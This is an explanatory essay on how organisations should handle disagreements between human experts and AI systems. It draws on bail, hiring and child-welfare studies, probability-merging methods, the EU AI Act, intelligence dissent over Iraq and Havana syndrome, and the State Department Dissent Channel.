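Professionals usually have more information than the AI, whereas people in experiments often do not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A scoring tool estimated that risk and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

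It is hard to tell which overrides were right, because a defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a new offence outside. But defendants came before strict or lenient judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the records of judges who released more people to estimate what defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that strictness or leniency did not itself count as a mistake.

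Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random. These shares depend heavily on the estimates for detained defendants. Assuming the best or the worst about all of these defendants would put the share of judges doing worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several ways of making the estimates gave similar results, however.

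The best judges were no more experienced than the rest and overrode the tool about as often. All the judges received a report with details the tool ignored, such as the defendant's housing and a court officer's notes. The best judges seem to have picked out the details that mattered. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

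Some overrides may be sensible even when misconduct rises. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed the first randomised trial of giving judges a pretrial score, found signs that a different tool's recommendations were harsher than necessary. A judge who releases more people than such a tool recommends may be weighing the harm of needless detention correctly. Angelova and colleagues excluded such disagreements about which error is worse from their comparison by holding the release rate fixed.

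### Hiring managers who overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that hired people for routine service work. The median worker left after 99 days. To find people who would stay longer, the firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whom they liked. With the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

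The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a worse colour rating while a better-rated applicant went without a job. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with hires staying 6–7% less time. The firms' data did not include job offers, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after the green ones had turned down offers.

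To get round this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than the yellows, a difference that could be chance. The researchers found no sign that the exceptions made up for leaving early by working faster.

These managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. An analyst who follows the same country for ten years may learn more, if someone tells them how the forecasts turned out.

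### Child-welfare staff who saw faulty scores

Staff did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labeled investigation mandatory, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval. The county later found that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs, often zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated these scores correctly and checked what staff had done when they saw the wrong ones.

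Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory but only 57% of those the fault had wrongly marked. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the staff seem to have chosen well.

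The main reason is probably that they had heard the call and could still open the county's records, which showed the correct family history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and staff who have only worked with a score might not check the records.

A worker who ignored the score and read the records would also appear to have corrected it. But staff didn't ignore the score altogether, since the share of calls meeting the mandatory threshold that were investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool.

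### Information the system lacked

A person's extra information improves an override only if it is a good guide to the outcome and the person gives it the right weight. In Allegheny, the staff had information that the system lacked, and their overrides helped. The judges and the hiring managers had extra information too, but most of the judges used it badly. A correct family record is a good guide when the tool has received a zero in its place, whereas an impression from a job interview may not be.

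The studies also tested different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff overrode the tool more often when its score was wrong. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' decisions were better than the tool's overall. Staff can override wrong scores more often than right ones and still make worse decisions than the tool overall. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 mandatory flags are wrong, and that staff override 43% of the wrong ones and 33% of the right ones. (The first rate is Allegheny's, and together they give its overall rate of 34%. The share of wrong flags is invented.) Staff would then override 43 wrong flags and 297 right ones. In Allegheny, overriding a correct score was not necessarily a mistake, because an agency may have good reasons not to investigate a high-risk family again so soon. Overriding a correct assessment would be a mistake on a pure question of fact,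 such as what a ship is carrying.

An adjudicator can therefore start by asking the expert, "What information do you have that the AI didn't?" If the expert names an intercepted call, the adjudicator can check the call and ask how often such calls have proved reliable. If the expert says only that the conclusion feels wrong, the bail and hiring studies are a reason to be cautious about overriding the AI, unless this expert's earlier overrides have a good record.

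### Written reasons and approvals

Under the second arrangement, the AI's answer is the default, and that alone changes people's decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the prediction. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how much a judge risks by making a decision. A judge who follows one can probably share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

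Having to get a supervisor's approval for an override pushes staff further toward accepting the AI's answer. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that after a tool used in immigration detention stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers overrode it only slightly more often, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse decisions to release. A review step meant to catch bad overrides had reinforced a change in the tool. One remedy is to send supervisors a random sample of cases in which staff accepted the AI's answer, so that staff sometimes have to explain agreement as well.

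Public scrutiny can make experts follow an algorithm more often without much improving outcomes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed.

A useful override form would ask which kind of reason the expert has:

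- a relevant fact that the AI did not have
- an error in what the AI was given
- a type of case on which nobody has tested the AI
- a different reading of the same evidence

Someone else can often check the first three within minutes. The fourth should go to an adjudicator or into a merged estimate. Even a true fact may matter little, as the out-of-state addresses show, so the form should also include an estimate of how much the fact changes the probability. None of these field studies compared overrides with and without written reasons, so an organisation would have to run its own test of the form.

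An institution could also give more freedom to people with a good record of overrides, since a rule that suits the best tenth of the judges would be wrong for the rest. But the judges averaged about 600 cases each, and few analysts will have nearly that many. An analyst who is right in 13 of 20 overrides looks skilled, though someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about 13% of the time.

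### Dividing cases by type

If an organisation knows which cases its experts handle better, it can assign those cases to them in advance and the rest to the AI. Each case then gets only one answer, which avoids many disputes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 questions are routine and 300 are unusual. The AI is right on 95% of the routine questions and 75% of the unusual ones, and the expert is right on 85% of both. The AI alone gets 890 right and the expert alone gets 850. Giving the routine questions to the AI and the unusual ones to the expert gets 920 right.

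*AutoAnalysis* found better results in studies where people and AI handled different parts of the work than in studies where they didn't. This is only weak evidence that dividing the work helps, because the studies may have differed in other ways too. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and their small average gain could have been due to chance.

It is hard to decide which cases should go to the expert and which to the AI. Dividing them by features that someone can see before either side answers, such as the language of a document or the type of sensor, is safer than sending the expert whatever the AI is unsure about, as in the Dutch mammography study described earlier. Relying on the AI's confidence would have done little good in the tests by Xu and colleagues, because it was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. The division also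 goes out of date as models improve. If a new model reaches 88% on the unusual questions, leaving them to the expert means nine fewer right answers.

### Merging 30% and 80%

When the expert and the AI both give probabilities, the organisation doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose that the expert puts the chance of a nuclear cargo at 30% and the AI puts it at 80%. The simplest merger is the average:

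$$\frac{0.30 + 0.80}{2} = 0.55$$

A second method averages the log-odds. As odds, 30% becomes 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and 80% becomes 0.8/0.2 = 4. Their natural logarithms are −0.85 and 1.39, which average 0.27. Turning that back into odds gives $e^{0.27} = 1.31$, and the probability is

$$\frac{1.31}{1 + 1.31} \approx 0.57.$$

The two averages are close here but differ more when one estimate is near 0% or 100%. For estimates of 50% and 99%, the simple average is about 75% and the log-odds average is 91%. Averaging log-odds gives a very confident party more influence, which is a bad idea if the model gives estimates of 99% too often.

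Neither average can exceed 80%, but the correct probability is sometimes higher. Suppose that 20% of ships of this kind carry nuclear parts, and that the expert and the AI both started from this base rate. Suppose also that the expert then used only an informant's report, that the AI used only shipping records, and that the two sources err independently.

By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. The base rate of 20% is odds of 0.25. The informant's report took the expert from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.71. The records took the AI from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16. Applying both factors to the starting odds gives

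$$0.25 \times 1.71 \times 16 = 6.86, \qquad \frac{6.86}{1 + 6.86} \approx 0.87.$$

The combined probability is higher than either estimate because both sources provided evidence for a nuclear cargo. Although the expert's estimate was only 30%, it was above the base rate, so the informant's report made a nuclear cargo more likely.

The calculation goes wrong if both had read the same thing, because it then counts that evidence twice. Let $O_E$ and $O_A$ be the expert's and the AI's odds, $O_0$ the starting odds, and $s$ the factor by which the shared evidence changes the odds. Dividing by $s$ removes the double counting:

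$$O = \frac{O_E \times O_A}{O_0 \times s}$$

| What both had read | $s$ | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 1 | 87% |
| Everything the expert used | 1.71 | 80% |
| A report that alone raises 20% to 50% | 4 | 63% |
| Everything the AI used | 16 | 30% |

Every row has the same two estimates, yet the right answer ranges from 30% to 87%. In the third row, both parties should have estimated 50% based on the shared report alone. The expert ended at 30%, so the expert's other evidence must have counted against a nuclear cargo. In the last row, the expert had seen everything the AI had and more, so the right answer is the expert's. Someone therefore has to compare the two lists of evidence before combining the estimates.

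A reviewer can roughly estimate $s$ by running the model in a new session with only the base rate and the shared documents, and seeing how far the model's estimate moves. Because this value of $s$ will be uncertain, working out the answer for several values is worthwhile.

The formula also assumes that both parties weighed the shared evidence correctly. If they read the same file and still reached 30% and 80%, they disagree about what it means, and there is no separate evidence to multiply. An average is better in that case, perhaps with more weight on the party with the better record. Both figures need correcting for calibration before they are combined. If events the model rates at 80% happen only 60% of the time, the answer in the first row falls from 87% to 72%.

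Merging can work in practice. When Agarwal and colleagues combined radiologists' unaided estimates with an AI's predictions, the result beat the AI alone. But the benefit can be small, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, where the gain was 0.4 points. Steyvers and colleagues give theoretical conditions under which a person and a model together beat several people or several models, but *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that their analysis assumes the parameters of each party's judgments are already known. An organisation with a new model and few past cases has to guess them.

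### The odds at Abbottabad

In spring 2011 President Obama himself had to combine conflicting human estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, said 60–80%, according to CFR's *Osama bin Laden's Death One Month Later*. A red team, a group assigned to challenge the case, said 30–40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014).

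Obama called it a coin flip. After the raid he told CBS that "this was still a 55/45 situation", The Washington Times reported. Using the middle of each range, the simple average of the four estimates is 65% and the log-odds average is 71%. Treating the estimates as independent evidence, with a starting point of 50%, would have given 97%. That would have been a serious mistake, because Morell attributed the gap to differences in people's experience, not in the intelligence they had.

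Friedman told KUNC that by settling on 50-50, Obama had in effect given the most weight to the lowest estimates, which were the least credible. Friedman would have given the president a weighted average and, separately, a statement of how much confidence people had in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one number without any logical loss.

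*The Point Of Probabilities* disputes their view that Obama concluded the odds were about even. It cites his later complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". On this reading, he meant that nobody knew and that he had to decide anyway.

The choice of formula probably made little difference to the decision. Obama ordered the raid while treating the odds as roughly even, so an estimate of 65% or 71% would only have strengthened the case. An adjudicator should therefore find out how high a probability the decision-maker needs in order to act before spending a day combining the estimates.

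### Whether human oversight makes a system safer

Many governments respond to worries about AI by requiring that a person be able to overrule it. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules can make matters worse. People often can't correct the system, but the rule makes the system look safe, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool and point to the human in charge.

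The supreme courts of Indiana, in *Malenchik*, and Wisconsin, in *Loomis*, allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing and relied on the judges' discretion over how much weight to give them. Neither court based its decision on evidence that judges use that discretion well. The bail study suggests that many would not, although it looked at a different decision and a different tool.

People do sometimes correct a system, as the Allegheny staff did. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a sentencing tool in Virginia that would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it. They often didn't, which reduced both the harm and the benefits. But overrides can also do harm. The same paper reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial disparities.

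Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A defendant may have a right to a decision from someone who can hear an objection and answer for the result. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it does not show that the person will catch errors. An agency that claims both benefits should justify each separately.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. This criticism does not imply that agencies should remove the human and let the tool decide. The agency would have to justify using the system and evaluate it, and the proposal would then need democratic review and approval. An intelligence agency would struggle to hold a public review of a classified model, but a legislature's oversight committee could ask for the same evidence. The agency would need to show how often its staff overrode the model and how often they were right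 to do so.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as it currently stands, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). These systems include many used in areas such as hiring and policing. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The Act does not cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

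Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the article's start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

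The AI Act's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is modest and vague. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that it would be hard to enforce, and that the Act pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias because it concentrates on the companies that supply AI. An overseer with 30 seconds per case may be aware of automation bias and still have no time to open the file. Article 14 also requires that people be able to override the system, but it doesn't require testing whether their overrides make its decisions more accurate.

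The EU AI Act prohibits acting on a match from AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. The rule protects people from false matches because either reviewer can prevent action by rejecting the match. It does not address matches that the system misses, because no one is asked to review them.

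## Showing the decision-maker the view that lost

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, an adjudicator who picks the right side three times out of four still rejects the correct answer in 55 of the 220 disagreements. A decision-maker who sees only the winning answers can't tell that anyone disputed those 55. Seeing the losing view may prompt them to ask for another check before they do something they can't undo, though it won't tell them who is right. US intelligence agencies have recorded dissent in their estimates since the 1950s. In their best-documented failure, over Iraq in 2002, some dissenters were right and had put their views in writing.

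### How a dissent gets into an estimate

Agency representatives go through a draft National Intelligence Estimate line by line to produce a text that gives the agencies' collective judgment without unnecessary hedging, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). A representative who cannot persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote, and longer dissents go into a text box. A panel of outside experts then usually reads the draft, and the drafters add a summary of the panel's views.

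Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for estimates until 1967, wrote that an estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence. Agency heads could argue with the director when they met, but they could not outvote him.

There are good reasons to press for a single text. The reader usually has to act on one answer, and people who argue over a sentence sometimes discover that they meant the same thing. An agency that can always add a footnote has less reason to explain itself or compromise, and officials who dislike the main judgment can quote the footnote instead. Publishing disagreements also creates a security risk. National Intelligence Council officials told Senate staff that they do not mention disagreements between agencies in public documents, because a foreign government could learn which cover story Americans would believe.

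Agreed wording can hide a disagreement, as it did over Yugoslavia in 1951, and a compromise can leave one out altogether, as happened with Sam Adams's count of communist forces in 1967. On balance, showing dissent seems better, as long as the text still gives a main answer, because busy readers can skip a footnote but can't consider a view that the drafters left out.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and they later got samples from a seized shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely to be bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq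 already made. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with Energy.

A commission appointed by President George W. Bush later went through the evidence. The table draws mainly on the WMD Commission's *Case Study*.

| Clue | Why the CIA and DIA suspected centrifuges | What counted against this |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | They took it as a sign of nuclear use | Fourteen countries used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared its own use in 1996 |
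| Dimensions | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Too narrow and thick-walled for a good centrifuge, according to Energy, and identical to the tubes in the Nasser 81 |
| Manufacturing tolerances | Tighter than a rocket seemed to need | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when copying a design |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube seemed high | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27, even without the tight tolerances |
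| Iraq's claim that they were for rockets | They called it a cover story | International inspectors later found that it fitted the evidence in Iraq |

The size of the order was also odd. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with these rotors to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. Energy pointed out that no country secretly building a bomb had ever run so many. The CIA reasonably answered the objection about poor design by arguing that Iraq would build what it could, and that aluminium rotors were the only kind it had made without extensive foreign help. Even Energy agreed that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge.

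Analysts should have found it much easier to establish that the tubes suited rockets. But the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, wrongly judged them a poor choice for rocket bodies, which made the CIA's analysts more confident that they were for centrifuges. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket. The Energy Department had published them in an August 2001 report, which the analysts said they never received. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

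A policymaker could not have learned what the tubes were for by deferring to the specialists, because the rocket specialists doubted that they were for rockets and the centrifuge specialists doubted that they were for centrifuges. Comparing the tubes with an actual Iraqi rocket would have helped. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that the rocket programme best explained the purchases. It found no evidence that Iraq had tried after 1991 to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons.

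### Where readers could find the dissents

Senators asked for an estimate in September 2002, while Congress was debating military action. The drafters circulated a text on 23 September and held one all-day meeting on the 25th, and the agency heads approved the estimate on 1 October. The schedule left no time for the outside panel. The council's vice chairman later said outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus".

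The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) presented the disputes at the front of the classified estimate. Three days later the government released the CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

| Majority judgment | Dissent | In the classified key judgments | In the public paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tubes are evidence of uranium enrichment | Energy: the tubes are probably not part of a nuclear programme | One sentence in brackets, straight after the majority view | "Some" specialists disagree |
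| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme | INR: the evidence is inadequate | A box at the end, with a pointer to it in the first paragraph | "Most analysts" agree, with no account of the other view |
| Iraq's drones are probably for biological weapons | Air Force intelligence: they are mainly for reconnaissance | A separate paragraph | "Most analysts" agree, with no account of the other view |

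The classified version did not hide these three dissents, but the phrase "most agencies" was misleading. The agencies split four to two on the tubes. Two of the four, the National Security Agency and the imagery agency, each collect one kind of intelligence and do not analyse all the sources together. Among the agencies that do, the split was two to two.

The count also left out the agencies' reasons. Energy agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme but rejected what the others considered the best evidence for it. It relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, which no other agency gave much weight. Reports of a deal with Niger turned out to rest on forged documents. INR had called the African claims "highly dubious", but the claims were on page 24 and INR's comment was on page 84, in an annex about the tubes. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the drafters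 had put the comment there by accident, partly because they were in a hurry.

The public paper was much worse. Work on it had begun in May, and the officer in charge did not know in whose name the government would publish it, so he told the drafters to avoid "we". They deleted "we judge" and "we assess", which turned several judgments into statements of fact. They also cut the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, and added that Iraq could use biological weapons against the US homeland. The government released the original key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion. In June 2004 the CIA was still withholding almost all the rest, according to the National Security Archive (2004).

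Senior officials were better informed than the public. The president's summary of the estimate included INR's view, and the CIA told policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but the CIA's wording favoured its own side. In one paper, its analysts described those who thought the tubes were for rockets as "some" and the Army center that doubted this as the "national experts". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that INR's dissent on uranium was missing from some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration.

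### Wrong analysis and badly presented dissent

The two inquiries found both problems, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. The WMD Commission called the error on the tubes a failure of analysis, because facts that could have settled the question were available. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's major key judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which led analysts to explain away evidence that it didn't. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The committee also rejected haste as the cause of the fundamental errors, though several analysts thought more time would have improved the wording.

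Better presentation would have helped readers most on the nuclear question and the drones, although even INR thought that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep or acquire nuclear-weapons capabilities. Better presentation would have helped little with the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because no agency formally dissented from it. An organisation also cannot show a disagreement that nobody records. One INR analyst, for example, disagreed with the judgment on drones but did not join the Air Force's dissent, and thought the rushed process was probably why.

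No one can know whether a fairer public paper would have changed the decision to go to war. When the Senate committee issued its last reports on the subject in 2008, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was contradicted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* reports that the committee's senior Republican, Christopher Bond, accused the Democrats of cherry-picking.

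Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty. The National Intelligence Council began printing a box headed "What We Mean When We Say" in its products to explain its terms for likelihood and confidence, and Directive 203 later set common standards. But agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant and seemed to choose "moderate" by default, according to a staff paper released by ODNI (2024) and based on information up to April 2019.

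### An open split over Havana syndrome

Since late 2016, American diplomats and spies have reported headaches, vertigo and other symptoms, first in Cuba and then elsewhere. Some of them blame a foreign weapon. The government calls these cases "anomalous health incidents". The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) gives the agencies' positions in its opening summary. Five agencies thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, two of them with moderate-to-high confidence and three with moderate confidence. Two others thought it "unlikely", with low confidence, because of gaps in the intelligence.

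By January 2025 those two had moved further from the majority view. The next version, the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), separates two questions that a single verdict would have combined.

| | Five agencies | One agency | Another agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a foreign actor have a weapon that could cause some of the symptoms? | Very unlikely | Likely | Roughly even chance |
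| Has a foreign actor used one on a small number of the people affected? | Very unlikely | Roughly even chance | Unlikely |

A reader learns on the first page how far apart the agencies are, that the minority has low confidence, and that it changed its mind because of reports about foreign weapons research. The drafters also worked with analysts new to the subject to list four ways the main judgment could be wrong, including a covert operation that had escaped detection. This is much more useful than "most agencies believe". But the public version doesn't name the agencies, so readers can't consider their expertise as they could with the Department of Energy in 2002. Former officials told CNN that one of the two agencies in the minority was the National Security Agency, KION reported.

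Readers still interpreted the split differently. An intelligence official called the change "subtle", according to VOA. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Sean Savett on Anomalous Health Incidents* (2025) called it a "shift in key judgments" that showed why research had to continue.

In June 2026 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew both assessments. Her office's memo alleged that they had selectively excluded intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, according to Lillis, in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*. The memo also alleged that the drafters had left out information about the quality of their sources, according to 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026). *Tulsi’s Final Intelligence Failure*, a Steady State commentary otherwise critical of Gabbard,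 accepted these reasons. But such withdrawals may also be suspect. The CIA had ordered the retraction or revision of 19 other products that February, and Stabile, in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, argues that at least one of those decisions was political. A government task force on the incidents was still working in July, according to Biddle (2026), in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies*.

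The published summaries aren't enough to determine whether the memo's charges are true. They show that agencies disagreed, but not whether somebody had kept a relevant report from all of them. To check this, a reviewer needs a list of what each side saw and what the drafters left out.

### A record of a disagreement with an AI

A record of a disagreement between an expert and an AI system can be short. It needs the first judgment of each, copied unchanged from the log; the cause of the difference; the decision, with the name and reasons of whoever made it; and the evidence that would reverse the decision. The example entry below is invented.

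| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Are the vacuum pumps on this ship meant for a uranium enrichment plant? |
| Analyst, 09:10, before seeing the AI assessment | 25%, low confidence. The pumps look too small in the only photograph. |
| AI system, 09:12, without the analyst's view | 70%. The reviewer assigned low confidence. A shipping record links the buyer to a firm in the nuclear programme. |
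| Cause | Different trust in that record. Two firms share the buyer's name. Without the record, the AI's average over ten runs is 35%. |
| Decision | 30%. J. Marsh, duty adjudicator, who had no part in either judgment. The buyer's address matches the firm outside the programme. |
| Case for the losing view | The two firms may have the same owner, and nobody has checked. If they do, the AI's 70% is probably closer than our 30%. |
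| What would reverse the decision | Proof of common ownership would raise the estimate above 50%. The analyst will check the company register by 6 May. |
| Sent to | Fleet intelligence officer and sanctions desk |

The side whose view lost should write the case for it, because the winners may describe it badly. In June 2002, two CIA offices disagreed about Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. The counterterrorism office finished a paper on the subject without the regional office's agreement and mentioned the differing views in an introductory note. The regional analysts thought the note did not adequately describe the differences, and within four days someone had complained to the CIA's ombudsman. An AI system can't complain, so when its view loses, someone other than the adjudicator should write the case for that view and attach the system's original output.

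The conditions for reversal should include evidence that would only partly change the estimate. In 2023 the agencies said they would reexamine Havana syndrome if, for example, they found a medical syndrome linked to the people affected, or a specific device that had caused the harm and that an adversary was using at the time. The two agencies that changed their assessments in 2025 had weaker evidence than either. A condition such as "new information" is too vague to be useful, but one that requires courtroom proof may never be met.

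The list of recipients is there so that a correction reaches the people who read the original. In June 2003 CIA analysts told their director in a memo that they no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. They did not send the memo outside the agency, and a year later the Senate Intelligence Committee had found no published correction.

### Getting the dissent read

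The full record belongs in the log, but few decision-makers will look there. One of the INR analysts told Senate staff that many readers of an estimate never read past the key judgments. The losing view should appear next to the judgment it disputes, and somebody should check that it is still there each time the text is shortened. For the ship, the briefing could read: "The pumps are probably not for an enrichment plant (30%). The AI system put the chance at 70%, and its estimate would probably be more accurate than ours if the buyer and a nuclear supplier have the same owner, which we expect to know by 6 May." The confidence level should have its own sentence. If a language model writes the summary, a person should compare it with the record, since a model asked for three clear sentences may well cut the disagreement first.

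A dissent can also disappear when one assessment becomes the basis for another. The Senate committee called this "layering". In 2002 analysts treated a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity, and from this they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons. Largely on that basis, the estimate stated that Iraq had resumed producing them and might have up to 500 tons. Readers could not tell how much depended on the truck. If an analyst gives the ship's 30% to an AI system as background for its next question, the analyst should also include the 70% and the unresolved doubt about ownership.

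Wording can obscure a dissent even when it appears on the first page. "Some analysts disagree" leaves out who they are, how strongly they disagree and why. "Most assessments agree" is just as unhelpful if the majority is one model run ten times.

Showing every dissent would make the important ones hard to notice. An office with 220 disagreements in every 1,000 cases would attach a warning to more than one answer in five. Most would be false alarms, since the losing view is right in only a quarter of those disagreements, and readers would soon skip them. The reader's version should include a dissent if accepting it would change the decision, or if the losing side has the better record on that kind of question. A disagreement between estimates of 60% and 72% can usually stay in the log, as can one that disappeared once both sides used the same definition.

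This filter lets whoever applies it hide an awkward view. A simple safeguard is to let the expert insist that the briefing include a sentence on their view, but only a few times a year, so that they have to choose which disagreements matter most. An AI system can't insist on this, so a second reviewer could take a random sample of the rejected AI assessments that the briefing didn't mention and check whether the decision-maker would have wanted to know about them.

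## Protecting people who dissent after a decision

An expert's last formal chance to object is usually a dissent in the briefing. Once the decision-maker has chosen, an expert who still thinks the answer is wrong can carry on, ask for other work, talk to a journalist or resign. US diplomats can also send a confidential message to the Secretary of State through the State Department's Dissent Channel. Intelligence analysts who think someone has distorted their work can complain to an ombudsman.

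### How the Dissent Channel works

The channel came out of the Vietnam War. Kopp's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* describes diplomats in Vietnam who struggled to send home any report that cast doubt on US policy. One of them, Lars Hydle, recalled that the Saigon embassy kept changing reports to make the South Vietnamese government look better. His superiors feared that bad news would leak, but the journalist David Halberstam thought the suppression encouraged officers to leak to reporters like him. In 1970, some 250 State Department employees signed a protest against US military action in Cambodia. President Nixon wanted to fire the signers, but the department resisted.

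In February 1971 the State Department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement, but its first instructions didn't require anyone to act on these statements. A forum of younger officers objected, and in April 1972 the department set up a formal channel with an office responsible for it, according to Berndt and Holzer in *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, allows only US citizens employed by the department or its sister agencies to submit dissent messages. This excludes contractors and foreign staff, many of whom have local knowledge. In 2017, about 50,400 of the department's 75,400 employees were locally employed staff, most of them foreign citizens.

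Dissenters should try the ordinary routes first, but they need nobody's approval to send a Dissent Channel message. An ambassador must make sure it goes out promptly, even if they disagree with it. The message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, which passes copies to the Secretary and a few other senior officials. The staff must acknowledge it within two working days and should normally reply in substance within 30 to 60 working days. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) gives the same deadlines, so they were still in force then.

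The manual bans penalizing people for using the channel, discouraging them from using it, and revealing who wrote a message. A supervisor can't hold a message against its author in a performance review. The inspector general investigates complaints, and offenders risk anything from a reprimand to dismissal or, rarely, prosecution.

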